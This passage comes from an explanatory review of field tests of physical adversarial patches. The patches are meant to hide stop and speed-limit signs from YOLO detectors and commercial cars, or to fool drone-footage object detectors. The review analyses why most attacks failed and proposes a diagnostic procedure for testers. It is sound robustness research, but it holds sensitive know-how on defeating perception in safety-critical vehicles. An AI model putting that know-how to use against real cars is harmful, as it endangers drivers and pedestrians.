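None of the five attacks taken from earlier work made the car cross the stop line in any of ten runs at each speed. The tracker always picked up the sign while the car could still brake. Under one attack, for example, YOLOv3 detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and a car at 30 miles an hour needs about 15 metres to stop.

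Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to work best at distances where the car still has time to react. The table shows one speed for each detector.

| Detector and speed | Pattern | Frames in which the detector missed the sign | Runs in which the car crossed the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | original | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | redesigned | 87.8% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | original | 53.3% | 0% |
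| YOLOv3, 30 mph | redesigned | 70.4% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | original | 41.0% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | redesigned | 62.3% | 100% |

One pattern hid the sign in 71.2% of frames but never made the car cross the line, while another hid it in 62.3% of frames and made the car cross every time. These results come from different detectors and speeds, but they show that a per-frame average is a poor guide to whether the car will cross the line. Attacks succeeded less often against slower cars because they can brake later. At 25 miles an hour, the redesigned patterns succeeded in 40% of runs with YOLOv3. With YOLOv5, they succeeded in 10%, and only after a further change to the pattern.

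The 71.2% overstates the original pattern's effect, because YOLOv2 often missed the clean sign too. It never found the clean sign beyond 20 metres, and its miss rate was about 66% when averaged over the nine published rates. The original pattern therefore added only about 5 percentage points. For the simulated drives, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing patterns only at speeds where the car always stopped for a clean sign.

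The finding of no violations depends on the simulated car's settings. When the car braked more gently at 35 miles an hour, the original YOLOv5 pattern made it cross the line in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Ten runs without a violation are also consistent with a true violation rate of up to 31%.

Discarding detections independently in each frame may also matter. A typical tracker drops an object after, say, six misses in a row. If each frame has a 60% chance of a miss, the chance of six straight misses is about 5% if misses are independent, but it could be much higher if they cluster. Running the system on the filmed frames in their original order would have preserved any clusters.

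### Four commercial cars

Wang's second study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), used four borrowed or rented car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each shows the driver the stop signs or speed limits it recognises. Carmakers don't publish these systems, so the researchers used three methods, including Eykholt's, to compute patterns on two public detectors, then tested whether the patterns also worked on the cars.

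The researchers drove each car at 5 miles an hour towards a sign on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons with the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave five combinations of car and sign. With three attack methods and two public detectors, this made 30 tests, each run three times.

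In all 15 clean runs with the same set-up, the cars displayed the sign. The attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods. All six successes came from two patterns on one car's stop-sign function, where both worked every time.

Zero successes in three runs can't rule out a success rate as high as 71% for any one combination, although 84 failures in total make it very unlikely that many combinations had rates that high. The low speed is a bigger problem. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour, but only about 3 seconds at 35. The system therefore had roughly seven times as many frames to find the sign as it would on a city street, with hardly any motion blur.

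Part of the explanation may be that cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears from view. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each stationary car for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a perturbation has to work throughout the approach, because detecting the sign for about a second can be enough for the car to remember it. Making a false sign appear is much easier because the attack needs to succeed only once.

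They turned this into a score by dividing the approach into stretches, each as long as the car travels in the time it needs to memorise a sign:

chance of hiding the sign throughout = miss rate in stretch 1 × miss rate in stretch 2 × … × miss rate in the last stretch

If the miss rate is 50% in each of five stretches, the chance of hiding the sign in all five is only 3%. If a false sign appears at the same 50% rate, the chance that it appears at least once is 97%. On this score, Eykholt's method against YOLOv2 fell from an average of 56.8% to 6.6%.

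The six miss rates behind that 56.8% match those in Wang's 2023 study, where YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres. The miss rates of nearly 100% at long range are therefore no evidence that the pattern works. This problem affects the new score less than the average, because a clean sign that the detector always finds within 10 metres scores zero. But multiplying the rates assumes that misses in different stretches of the approach are independent. If low sun or an unusually good print affects the whole approach, the detector will miss the sign in every stretch more often than the score implies.

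Memory can't be the whole explanation either, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that two patterns fooled had it. Differences between the cars' recognition models may matter more, and the patterns may be poorly matched to most of those models.

An older study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving. Success depends so much on the particular car that neither a success on one nor a failure on four shows whether such attacks work on cars in general.

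### A failed attack in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did more than most studies to find out why an attack failed. The researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet, in 22 videos with and without printed patches. They put some patches on the Jeep's roof and others on the ground, and the largest were 4 feet square. They then ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage, three of them trained further on satellite or aerial images.

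The patches were meant to make the detector report objects that weren't there and miss real ones nearby. They worked well on image files. For the version of the detector trained on aerial pictures of cars, the larger patch cut mean average precision from 0.45 to zero, while a random patch of the same size cut it only to 0.27. But in the desert footage, Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a patch worked.

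They judged the footage by eye and don't give detection rates with and without the patches, so their clean footage can't reveal a small effect. But they made several useful checks:

- In close-up phone photographs of the prints, the detector reported many false objects on the patches. It reported none on a plain white wall.
- In a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached, it reported no false objects on the patches.
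- When they pasted a patch digitally into a desert picture, the attack worked again.
- When they shrank a pasted patch to 89.5% of its size, its effect disappeared.

The first check rules out a complete failure of printing, and the third shows that the desert background didn't protect the detector. Size is the most likely explanation. A patch 160 pixels wide would cover 48 metres in the satellite pictures used to compute it, but the print was about 1.2 metres wide. The researchers allowed for changes in size when computing only one of the patches, and that one failed too.

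Hartnett and colleagues' checks indicate that such patches stopped working at the sizes and in the lighting of the desert footage, even though the detectors themselves were easy to fool. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that such patches don't pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems.

### Did the system resist, or did the perturbation never reach it?

When an attack fails in the field, the system may have resisted it, or the conditions may have weakened the perturbation before it reached the model. Knowing which happened helps predict whether the next attempt will succeed. A larger print or a brighter day could restore a perturbation that the conditions had weakened, but wouldn't help much against a system that corrects its errors.

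The tester can tell these apart by recording the camera's frames during the drive. The tester first runs the classifier alone on the recorded frames of the altered sign, using the system's crops. If the classifier gets most of them right, the tester pastes the digital pattern into the frames of the clean sign, at the same size as the printed pattern in the recording, and runs the classifier again.

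| Clean sign in the field | Classifier on the recorded altered sign | Classifier on the pasted pattern | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | mostly wrong | not needed | Voting, tracking or memory corrected the errors |
| Recognised | mostly right | mostly wrong | Printing, light or blur weakened the pattern |
| Recognised | mostly right | mostly right | The classifier resists the pattern at this size |
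| Not recognised | any result | any result | The drive can't show whether the attack failed |

In the third row, pasting the pattern in at a larger size would show whether distance was the cause. Cropping the recorded frames again by hand, more tightly, can show whether loose cropping disrupted the pattern. It did if the classifier is right on the system's crops and wrong on the tighter ones.

Wang's 2023 study fits the first row for some of its attacks, because the detectors often missed the filmed signs but the simulated car still stopped. The desert test fits the second or third row, depending on how much of the failure was due to size. The first driving test by Lu and colleagues probably belongs with the desert test, since their camera never came close enough to record the perturbation.

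A failed test may also be too small to detect a modest effect, as with Shrestha and colleagues' 2026 test of printed vehicle decals.

The commercial cars can't be assigned to a row yet, because outsiders can't access their camera frames or run their classifiers separately. Wang and colleagues confirmed that their versions of the three methods worked against public detectors, with success rates of 60.5% to 98.7%. A tester could also mount a second camera beside the car's own and run one of those detectors on its footage of every drive. If the detector missed the altered sign while the car displayed it correctly, the pattern must have worked despite the lighting, distance and motion, and the car's own camera, model or software would explain the different result.
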